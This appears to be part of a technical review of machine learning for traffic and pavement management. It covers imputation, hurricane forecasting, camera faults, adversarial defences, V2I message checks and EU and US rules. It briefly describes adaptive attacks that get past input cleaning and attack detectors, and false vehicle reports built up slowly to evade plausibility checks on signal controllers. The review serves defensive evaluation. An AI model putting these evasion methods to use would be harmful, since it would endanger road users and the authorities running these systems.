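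Yu and Gao (2026), in *Pavement Missing Condition Data Imputation through Collective Learning-Based Graph Neural Networks*, tested a way to fill in missing pavement condition scores on records from the Austin district of Texas. They hid 30% of the 2018 scores, mostly in clusters along a route, because real gaps tend to occur that way. Their graph network estimates each hidden score from the road section's own history and its neighbours, then estimates again using both the known scores and the first estimates.

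The network put 77.3% of the hidden sections in the correct one of five condition classes, compared with 72.5% for an ordinary graph network and 71.2% for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Yu and Gao don't report the accuracy of always guessing the most common class, which could be high in a district where most roads are in good condition. They also chose which sections to hide without regard to condition, so the test doesn't cover a case like the flooded roads.

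An imputed score looks like a measured one once it is in the database. If the agency doesn't mark it as an estimate, a later forecasting model may learn from it as if somebody had inspected the road.

### Failed sensors and unusual traffic

Yin, Xue and colleagues (2026) explain in *From XXLTraffic to EvoXXLTraffic* that traffic forecasts face two kinds of distribution shift. Traffic can change at existing sensors, and the set of sensors can change. A public holiday causes a mild shift of the first kind. In *Efficient Prompt Learning for Traffic Forecasting* (2026), a model makes notable errors when flows change abruptly, unless it has a component that adapts to the new pattern.

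A hurricane evacuation combines both kinds. Millions of people may leave at once, and power cuts and flooding disable detectors as the storm approaches. Rafi and Hasan (2026), in *A Dynamic Graph Learning Framework for Network-Wide Traffic Prediction during Hurricane Evacuations*, trained a forecaster on eleven Florida hurricanes and tested it on a twelfth, Milton, using records from 7 and 8 October 2024. Their model builds a new graph every hour from the detectors still working, whereas a conventional graph network needs a fixed set of detectors.

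| Forecast | Average error, fixed graph (vehicles per hour) | Average error, changing graph (vehicles per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| One hour ahead | 199 | 179 |
| Six hours ahead | 403 | 370 |
| All six hours | 325 | 298 |

An error of 298 vehicles per hour is about 16% of the average flow of 1,838. Errors were larger on the main evacuation routes, averaging 475 on Interstate 4 and 461 on Interstate 75 for forecasts six hours ahead. Six-hour forecasts are the useful ones because opening the hard shoulder to traffic or reversing lanes takes hours. Rafi and Hasan cite a federal evaluation which found that a demand forecast during Hurricane Frances in 2004 influenced a decision not to reverse lanes on Interstate 75 in Georgia.

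More training data helped up to a point. Accuracy mostly improved as they added earlier hurricanes, then levelled off after five or six.

Rafi and Hasan also simulated sensor failures near one detector on Interstate 4. Removing data from the five detectors upstream for all six hours of input raised the percentage error at that detector only from 18.83% to 19.14%. This is encouraging, but the percentages are smaller than they would be on the usual scale because Rafi and Hasan divide each error by the sum of the true and forecast flows. A forecast of 683 vehicles when the true number is 1,000 therefore counts as an error of about 19%. The test also covers only one detector, and its own readings were never removed. Hurricane Milton made landfall on 9 October, so the two test days probably miss the worst of the outages.

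In all these tests, the program had information on which detectors had failed. A detector that keeps repeating its last reading is harder to handle, because it still appears to work. If it sticks at 60 mph while traffic slows to 20, the graph will still include the detector and pass the false reading to that detector's neighbours.

The recorded flows can also be wrong. Florida opened the hard shoulder during some of the hurricanes, but the sensors didn't count vehicles there. The forecasting model was therefore trained on totals that were too low on the roads where traffic was heaviest, and it would score well on a test using such data if it repeated the undercount.

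### Failures in operation

The clearest recent public accounts of failures on working roads concern speed cameras, and none shows that a neural network was at fault. In England, a fault in how some cameras respond to changing speed limits made their evidence unreliable. *Speed camera go-slow continues* (Ames, 2026) quotes ministers as saying that the fault affected 154 cameras on 440 miles of road, about 10% of the national strategic network. The Home Office withdrew its approval of the camera model in November 2026, and the cameras can no longer catch speeding drivers, according to *154 speed cameras deactivated as drivers are wrongly fined* (Jervis, 2026).

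Cunningham (2026) reports in *C&AG* that faults in two fixed cameras in Ireland invalidated more than 2,700 speeding offences. In Colorado Springs, a software update led to more than 2,000 incorrect citations (Blyn, 2026, *Over 2,000 Colorado Springs speeders accidentally double-charged due to software update*).

The English and Colorado failures arose in the connections and software around the cameras. A learned system has the same kinds of connections, and testing the network's accuracy on stored images would not reveal a fault in them. An update can also introduce a fault after the system has passed its tests.

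In England, National Highways found the fault after a driver challenged a speeding offence on the M5. About a month later, it told ministers that the problem was national. Drivers have a strong reason to dispute a wrong fine, but nobody is fined when a crack detector over-rates a road, so a similar fault in a pavement survey could last until an engineer notices that the scores don't match the road's condition.

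## Defences, fallbacks and legal duties

A model can be called robust only against a stated attack and within a stated budget, which limits how much the attack may change the input. A vendor could claim, for example, that a detector still finds a crack if no pixel changes by more than 8 steps out of 255. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model gets right under every change the budget allows.

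Testers cannot try every possible change to an image, so they can usually give only a range for robust accuracy. If an attack makes a crack detector fail on 40 of 100 images, and a mathematical proof rules out failure on 35 of the others, the robust accuracy is between 35% and 60%. A stronger attack could lower the upper limit, and a better proof could raise the lower one. Most published figures are upper limits, because most researchers run attacks without also proving robustness.

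### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, which protected some of the traffic forecasts described earlier, combines two searches. Song and colleagues write it for segmentation networks as

minimize over θ the average of L(θ, x, y) + λ × (largest L(θ, x + δ, y) for any δ within the budget)

The search inside the brackets is the attacker's problem described earlier. The developer then adjusts the weights θ to keep the loss low after the attacker's change to the image. The parameter λ sets how much attacked images count relative to unaltered ones.

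In adversarial training, developers use a few gradient steps to approximate the image change that produces the largest loss. With seven steps, each update takes about nine passes through the network, compared with one in ordinary training. Seven of the passes are for finding the change, and two are for training on the attacked and unaltered images.

Song and colleagues' own version, EroSeg, first attacks the pixels that the network classifies with less than 80% confidence, then spreads to the others. These are the class IoU scores, in percent, for one network on street scenes:

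| Training | No attack | 10-step attack | 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.1 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Standard adversarial, 3 steps | 52.6 | 28.5 | 19.2 |
| EroSeg, 3 steps | 53.4 | 30.5 | 21.0 |
| Standard adversarial, 7 steps | 46.7 | 30.6 | 21.9 |
| EroSeg, 7 steps | 50.9 | 33.1 | 25.4 |

The best version gains 24 points under the longer attack and loses 9 when there is no attack. On these figures, it beats ordinary training on average only if attackers alter more than about 28% of the images. An agency might still want it even if they alter fewer, since an attacker would pick the images where a mistake would do the most harm.

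The 20-step scores probably overestimate robust accuracy. Every hardened network lost another 8 to 10 points when the attack went from 10 steps to 20, and Song and colleagues don't report how these networks perform against EroSeg itself. In Halmosi and colleagues' tests, a network trained on a mixture of attacked and unaltered images scored zero under a stronger set of attacks. EroSeg training also uses a mixture, and it doesn't yet work for networks that draw boxes, such as the Texas crack detectors.

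### Cleaning the input

Another approach is to try to remove the attack from the image without changing the network. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several such methods against adversarial training. The tests used a YOLOv8 network that finds stop signs and the network that estimates the distance to the car ahead in OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system.

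Median blurring replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. Randomization resizes the image, pads it or adds noise at random. Diffusion repair rebuilds the image using a generative network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. The table shows average distance errors under Auto-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. A positive error means the estimated distance to the car is too large.

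| Defence | Error at 0–20 m (metres) | Error at 60–80 m (metres) | Extra time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 8.5 | – |
| Median blurring | 25.6 | 2.2 | About 20 milliseconds |
| Randomization | 5.0 | −21.3 | About 20 milliseconds |
| Training on a mix of attacks | 5.8 | 1.5 | None |
| Diffusion repair | 5.0 | −3.8 | 1 to 2 seconds |

Randomization works well at close range, but a distant car covers few pixels, and the random changes destroy the little detail it has. Diffusion repair is far too slow for a moving car, but it could suit a pavement survey, where a delay of weeks is normal. Texas surveys 100,000 lane miles a year. At one image per 20 feet, that would give about 26 million images, which 20 machines could repair in a month.

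Chen and colleagues warn that training on a mix of attacks harms long-range estimates, and cite an average error of −43 metres. That figure comes from a single test, with random noise at 60 to 80 metres. Under the three calculated attacks, the same model's average error at that range was at most 1.5 metres. The noise may have exposed a real weakness, but one outlier is weak evidence that mixed training harms long-range estimates in general.

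For stop signs, the mAP50 scores in percent were:

| Defence | Random noise | Fast gradient sign | Auto-PGD | RP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5 | 72.7 | 95.1 | 89.0 |
| Median blurring | 94.6 | 85.5 | 98.8 | 89.5 |
| Randomization | 83.0 | 75.6 | 93.4 | 87.4 |
| Training on a mix of attacks | 90.6 | 88.6 | 87.9 | 82.0 |
| Diffusion repair | 99.5 | 97.8 | 99.5 | 93.7 |

Training on the mix raised two of these scores and lowered the other two, although the network found a larger share of the signs in all four tests. Training on RP2 alone was worse, cutting the score under the fast gradient sign method to 40.8%, far below the score with no defence.

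The first row is odd because random noise did much more damage than Auto-PGD, normally one of the strongest attacks. Chen and colleagues think the task was easy because the detector looked for only one kind of object. Auto-PGD may also have been poorly suited to the detector, or the noise may have been larger than the attack's perturbations. Whatever the reason, these scores are weak evidence of how the detector would perform in the worst case.

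Median blurring also erases thin cracks from pavement images. A straight crack one pixel wide fills only three of the nine pixels in a 3 by 3 window, so the median is the brightness of the undamaged road around it. An agency would have to test any cleaning method on thin cracks before testing it against attacks.

### Detecting an attack

A detector is meant to flag attacked inputs so that the system can reject them. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) built one for self-driving cars and tested it in a driving simulator. It compares the overlapping views from three cameras, and each camera's current image with its previous one, because an attack often makes them inconsistent. Each check takes 0.16 milliseconds.

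The detector classified all 4,450 test examples correctly, but only 1,780 of them were normal images. Although none of those triggered a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.17% at the 95% confidence level. At 20 images a second, that would mean about 120 false alarms an hour.

The test also used the same three attacks as the training: blur from sound waves that disturb the camera's stabilizer, coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference, and calculated patterns that create ghost objects. Other methods trained only on normal images recognised the blur but couldn't tell images with ghost objects from normal ones. A new kind of attack might get past AD² in the same way.

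Sahu and colleagues suggest that an alarm could hand control to a backup with a few safe actions prepared in advance, but they leave this for later work.

### Certified bounds

A certified bound is a proof that no change within the budget can alter the output by more than a given amount. For a linear model, the proof takes one line: the model described earlier has 1,000 inputs and weights of 0.01, so a budget of ε can change its output by at most 1,000 × 0.01 × ε = 10 × ε. If the decision changes only when the output rises by 1.0, no budget below 0.1 can change it.

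A program can track the range of possible values through each layer of a deep network, but the ranges quickly become too wide. For example, two numbers inside a network might both equal an input between 4 and 6, and the next layer might subtract one from the other. The answer is always zero, but a program that treats the two ranges separately allows anything from −2 to 2. Developers can train a network to keep its ranges narrow, but this usually makes it somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs.

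Randomized smoothing avoids this by running the network on thousands of noisy copies of each image and taking the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and at least a share p of the copies would give that answer, where p is above one half, then no change smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter it. Φ⁻¹ converts the share into a number of standard deviations. Here the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 and p = 0.9, R is 0.32.

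In a grey image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, the proof covers a change of less than a tenth of one brightness step in every pixel. A false crack painted on the road would exceed that limit many times over. The proof is sound, but the changes it covers matter little on a road. The method also needs thousands of runs, which is a lot of computation for live video.

### Attackers who know the defence

Chen and colleagues appear to have generated the attacked images in their tests using the original, undefended networks. The results therefore show how well the defences work against an attacker who doesn't know they exist.

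An adaptive attacker designs the attack for the defended system. One of Chen and colleagues' cleaning methods reduces the number of brightness levels. If it rounds 256 levels down to 8, in steps of 32, most small changes disappear. But a pixel at 127 rounds down to 96, while one at 128 stays at 128, so an attacker who knows the rule can turn a change of 1 in a pixel into a change of 32 in the network's input.

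Rounding can also make an ordinary attack fail for a misleading reason. Small changes mostly have no effect on a rounded value, so its gradient is zero and the search stops. The attacker can calculate the gradient as if the rounding weren't there. Against randomization, they can average the gradient over many random versions. Against a detector, they can solve

maximize L(θ, x + δ, y) while keeping D(x + δ) below t

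where D is the detector's score and t is the level that raises an alarm.

Sahu and colleagues didn't test their detector against an adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows about the defence. They argue that evading it would take very precise sound waves or interference. That is reasonable for those two attacks but less convincing for ghost objects, which an attacker adds by editing the image. Zhang's tests on traffic forecasts included an adaptive attacker, so they are better evidence, even though the remaining errors were large.

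### What a signature proves

Attacks on traffic signals mostly relied on false reports, so they require different defences. A vehicle signs each vehicle-to-infrastructure (V2I) message with a secret key, and the roadside equipment checks the signature with the matching public key and a certificate.

| Problem | Does a valid signature prevent it? |
|---|---|
| An outsider invents a vehicle | Yes |
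| Somebody alters a message on its way | Yes |
| Somebody resends an old message | Yes, if the receiver checks the time |
| A vehicle's owner falsifies its position | No |
| One vehicle poses as several | Not if it holds several valid certificates |

The last problem results partly from protecting privacy. Connected vehicles often have several certificates valid at once, so that nobody can track a car by its signature. An authority can revoke the certificates of a device that sends false data, but someone must first detect that the data is false.

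### Could the queue be real?

A plausibility check compares a report with what traffic can physically do. Suppose that vehicles arrive in a lane at no more than 0.5 a second, or one every two seconds. In 10 seconds, the queue can then grow by at most

0.5 × 10 = 5 vehicles

A controller that applies this limit rejects a sudden false queue of 20, but accepts the same total if it builds up slowly:

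| Time (seconds) | Sudden false queue | Result | Gradual false queue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 10 | 20 | Rejected | 5 | Accepted |
| 20 | – | – | 10 | Accepted |
| 30 | – | – | 15 | Accepted |
| 40 | – | – | 20 | Accepted |

The check adds almost no burden, and with it the largest Cologne attack would take 40 seconds to reach its full effect. A second rule could require the reported queue to shrink during a green light, so the attacker would have to pretend that the invented vehicles had left and then build the queue up again. A stricter limit over a longer period would also help, but the upstream signal can release a real group of cars at close to the maximum rate, and the controller would then ignore them when they needed a green light.

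A second, independent sensor gives more protection. Suppose a loop detector at the entrance to the lane has counted three vehicles in those 40 seconds, while the messages claim a queue of 20. If the controller accepts at most two vehicles more than the loop has counted, the attacker can add only two false vehicles. The tolerance can't be zero, because loops miscount, so small falsifications will still pass, as many did in Wang's test of such a comparison.

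With two sensors, the controller can detect that one is wrong but not which. With three, it can take the median, so readings of 3, 4 and 20 give 4. This works as long as only one reading is false.

The sensors also have to fail independently. If each is wrong 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both are wrong at the same time 0.01% of the time. A camera and a radar that share a roadside cabinet lose that protection if someone breaks into the cabinet.

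### When the system should stop trusting the model

When a check fails, a signal can fall back to a fixed timetable, which ignores false reports along with real ones. In Cologne, however, the timetable's average wait of 38.9 seconds was longer than the wait under any attack through the north approach. An attacker who could deliberately trigger the fallback would therefore have caused longer waits than one who fooled the controller through that approach.

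False alarms have a price as well. If they put the junction on the timetable 5% of the time, the average wait rises from 5.3 seconds to

0.95 × 5.3 + 0.05 × 38.9 ≈ 7.0 seconds

At 8% it reaches about 8 seconds, which is the upper end of the earlier estimate for an ordinary actuated controller, so the learned controller no longer has an advantage. A better fallback would be actuated control from wired detectors, with the timetable used only if those fail too.

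Limits on automatic action reduce the harm from attacks that checks miss. In Cologne, a limit on each approach's share of green time over several minutes would work better than a maximum length for each green. The false reports raised the north approach's share from 46% to 66%, so a cap of 55% would have blocked more than half of the shift. The cap would also slow the response to a real surge in traffic, such as after a football match.

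Logs let engineers work out afterwards what happened. They need to record the inputs as they arrived, the model version, its output and the action taken, and they need to be stored on a computer that someone who controls the signal can't alter. The Cologne controller's inputs come to about 138,000 numbers a day, which are easy to store.

In a staged release, the model first runs without controlling anything, while engineers compare its outputs with those of the existing system. It then controls one junction at quiet times, and later more junctions. Months of normal traffic may contain no attack, so the engineers also have to feed the model false reports during the first stage. They should repeat those tests after each update.

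Repaving decisions take months, so an agency can check much more before it acts:

| Measure | Traffic signal | Repaving |
|---|---|---|
| Check on inputs | Automatic limits and a second sensor | Comparison with past surveys, and new measurements near a treatment threshold |
| Fallback | Actuated control, then a timetable | An engineer's inspection, or last year's score with normal wear |
| Limit on automatic action | Cap on each approach's share of green | No change of treatment without an engineer's approval |
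| Log | Every reading and phase change | Original images, model version and every edit to a score |
| Staged release | One junction at quiet times | One county, alongside the existing survey |

Slow, expensive defences such as diffusion repair belong in the last column. A signal needs defences that work within seconds and without a person.

### Road traffic in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, a category that includes safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 and redefined a safety component as a part intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. Software used only to improve performance or efficiency doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

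The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) came out in May, before the amendment. They classify a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk, but exclude an analytics platform that offers insights without directly changing how traffic is managed. A learned signal controller would therefore normally be covered, while a forecast that an operator reads on a screen would not. A European version of Interstate 24's variable speed limits would presumably be high-risk too, because they are meant to prevent crashes.

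Under the draft, assessors should consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. A vendor might therefore argue that a conflict monitor already stops the dangerous failures, but a monitor can't prevent the gridlock and blocked ambulances mentioned in another of the draft's signal-control examples.

The draft adds the condition that the system is high-risk only if a member state has identified the road authority or operator using it as a "critical entity" under a separate directive. This condition could exclude many cities. The law firm McCann FitzGerald points out in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) that the same system falls outside the category if an operator without that status uses it.

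Maintenance-planning software is harder to classify. The draft excludes predictive maintenance that is one precaution among several and not essential to safe operation. It includes software that detects the need for maintenance, for example by finding worn parts, if skipping the work could directly lead to physical harm. A pavement management system (PMS) that ranks roads for resurfacing is probably excluded as long as engineers still inspect them, while a monitor that an agency relies on to close a dangerous bridge is probably included. A crack detector could go from excluded to included if an agency stopped its other inspections, because no other check would then catch a structural failure that the detector missed.

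These readings could change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

The July amendment postponed the start of the duties for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already fall under certain EU product-safety laws, the duties start on 2 August 2028. A system in use before December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly, but one intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Most traffic signals belong to public authorities, so the 2030 deadline applies to many existing systems.

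### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The July amendment didn't change its wording. In the instructions, the provider must declare the system's accuracy and how it was measured. The system must cope as well as possible with errors and faults, for example through backup and fail-safe plans. It must also resist attempts by outsiders to change its outputs, with measures against data poisoning and adversarial examples where appropriate.

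The article sets no attack budget or minimum score and requires no test against an adaptive attacker. A provider could report good results against a weak attack and argue that this was appropriate. Technical standards might add these requirements, but they are late, which the amendment gives as one reason for the postponement.

The amendment also treats a product as meeting the cybersecurity duty if it satisfies certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. The accuracy and robustness duties still apply.

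### The United States

No federal US rule appears to put similar duties on AI in traffic management. The closest US documents are the NIST taxonomy and the federal rule on pavement data, both described earlier.

| Question | EU AI Act, Article 15 | NIST taxonomy | US pavement-data rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it binding? | Yes, for high-risk systems from December 2027 | No | Yes, for state departments |
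| Does it cover attacks on models? | Yes, in general terms | Yes, in detail | No |
| Does it require a measured error level? | Yes, set by the provider | No | Yes, set by the state |
| Does it apply to pavement scoring? | Probably not | An agency can choose to use it | Yes |

An American agency that wants enforceable duties has to put them in its contracts. It could require the vendor to state which attack and attack budget each robustness claim is based on, pay for a test by a tester who knows the defences, hand over the logs and give notice of every update. European agencies without critical-entity status are in much the same position.
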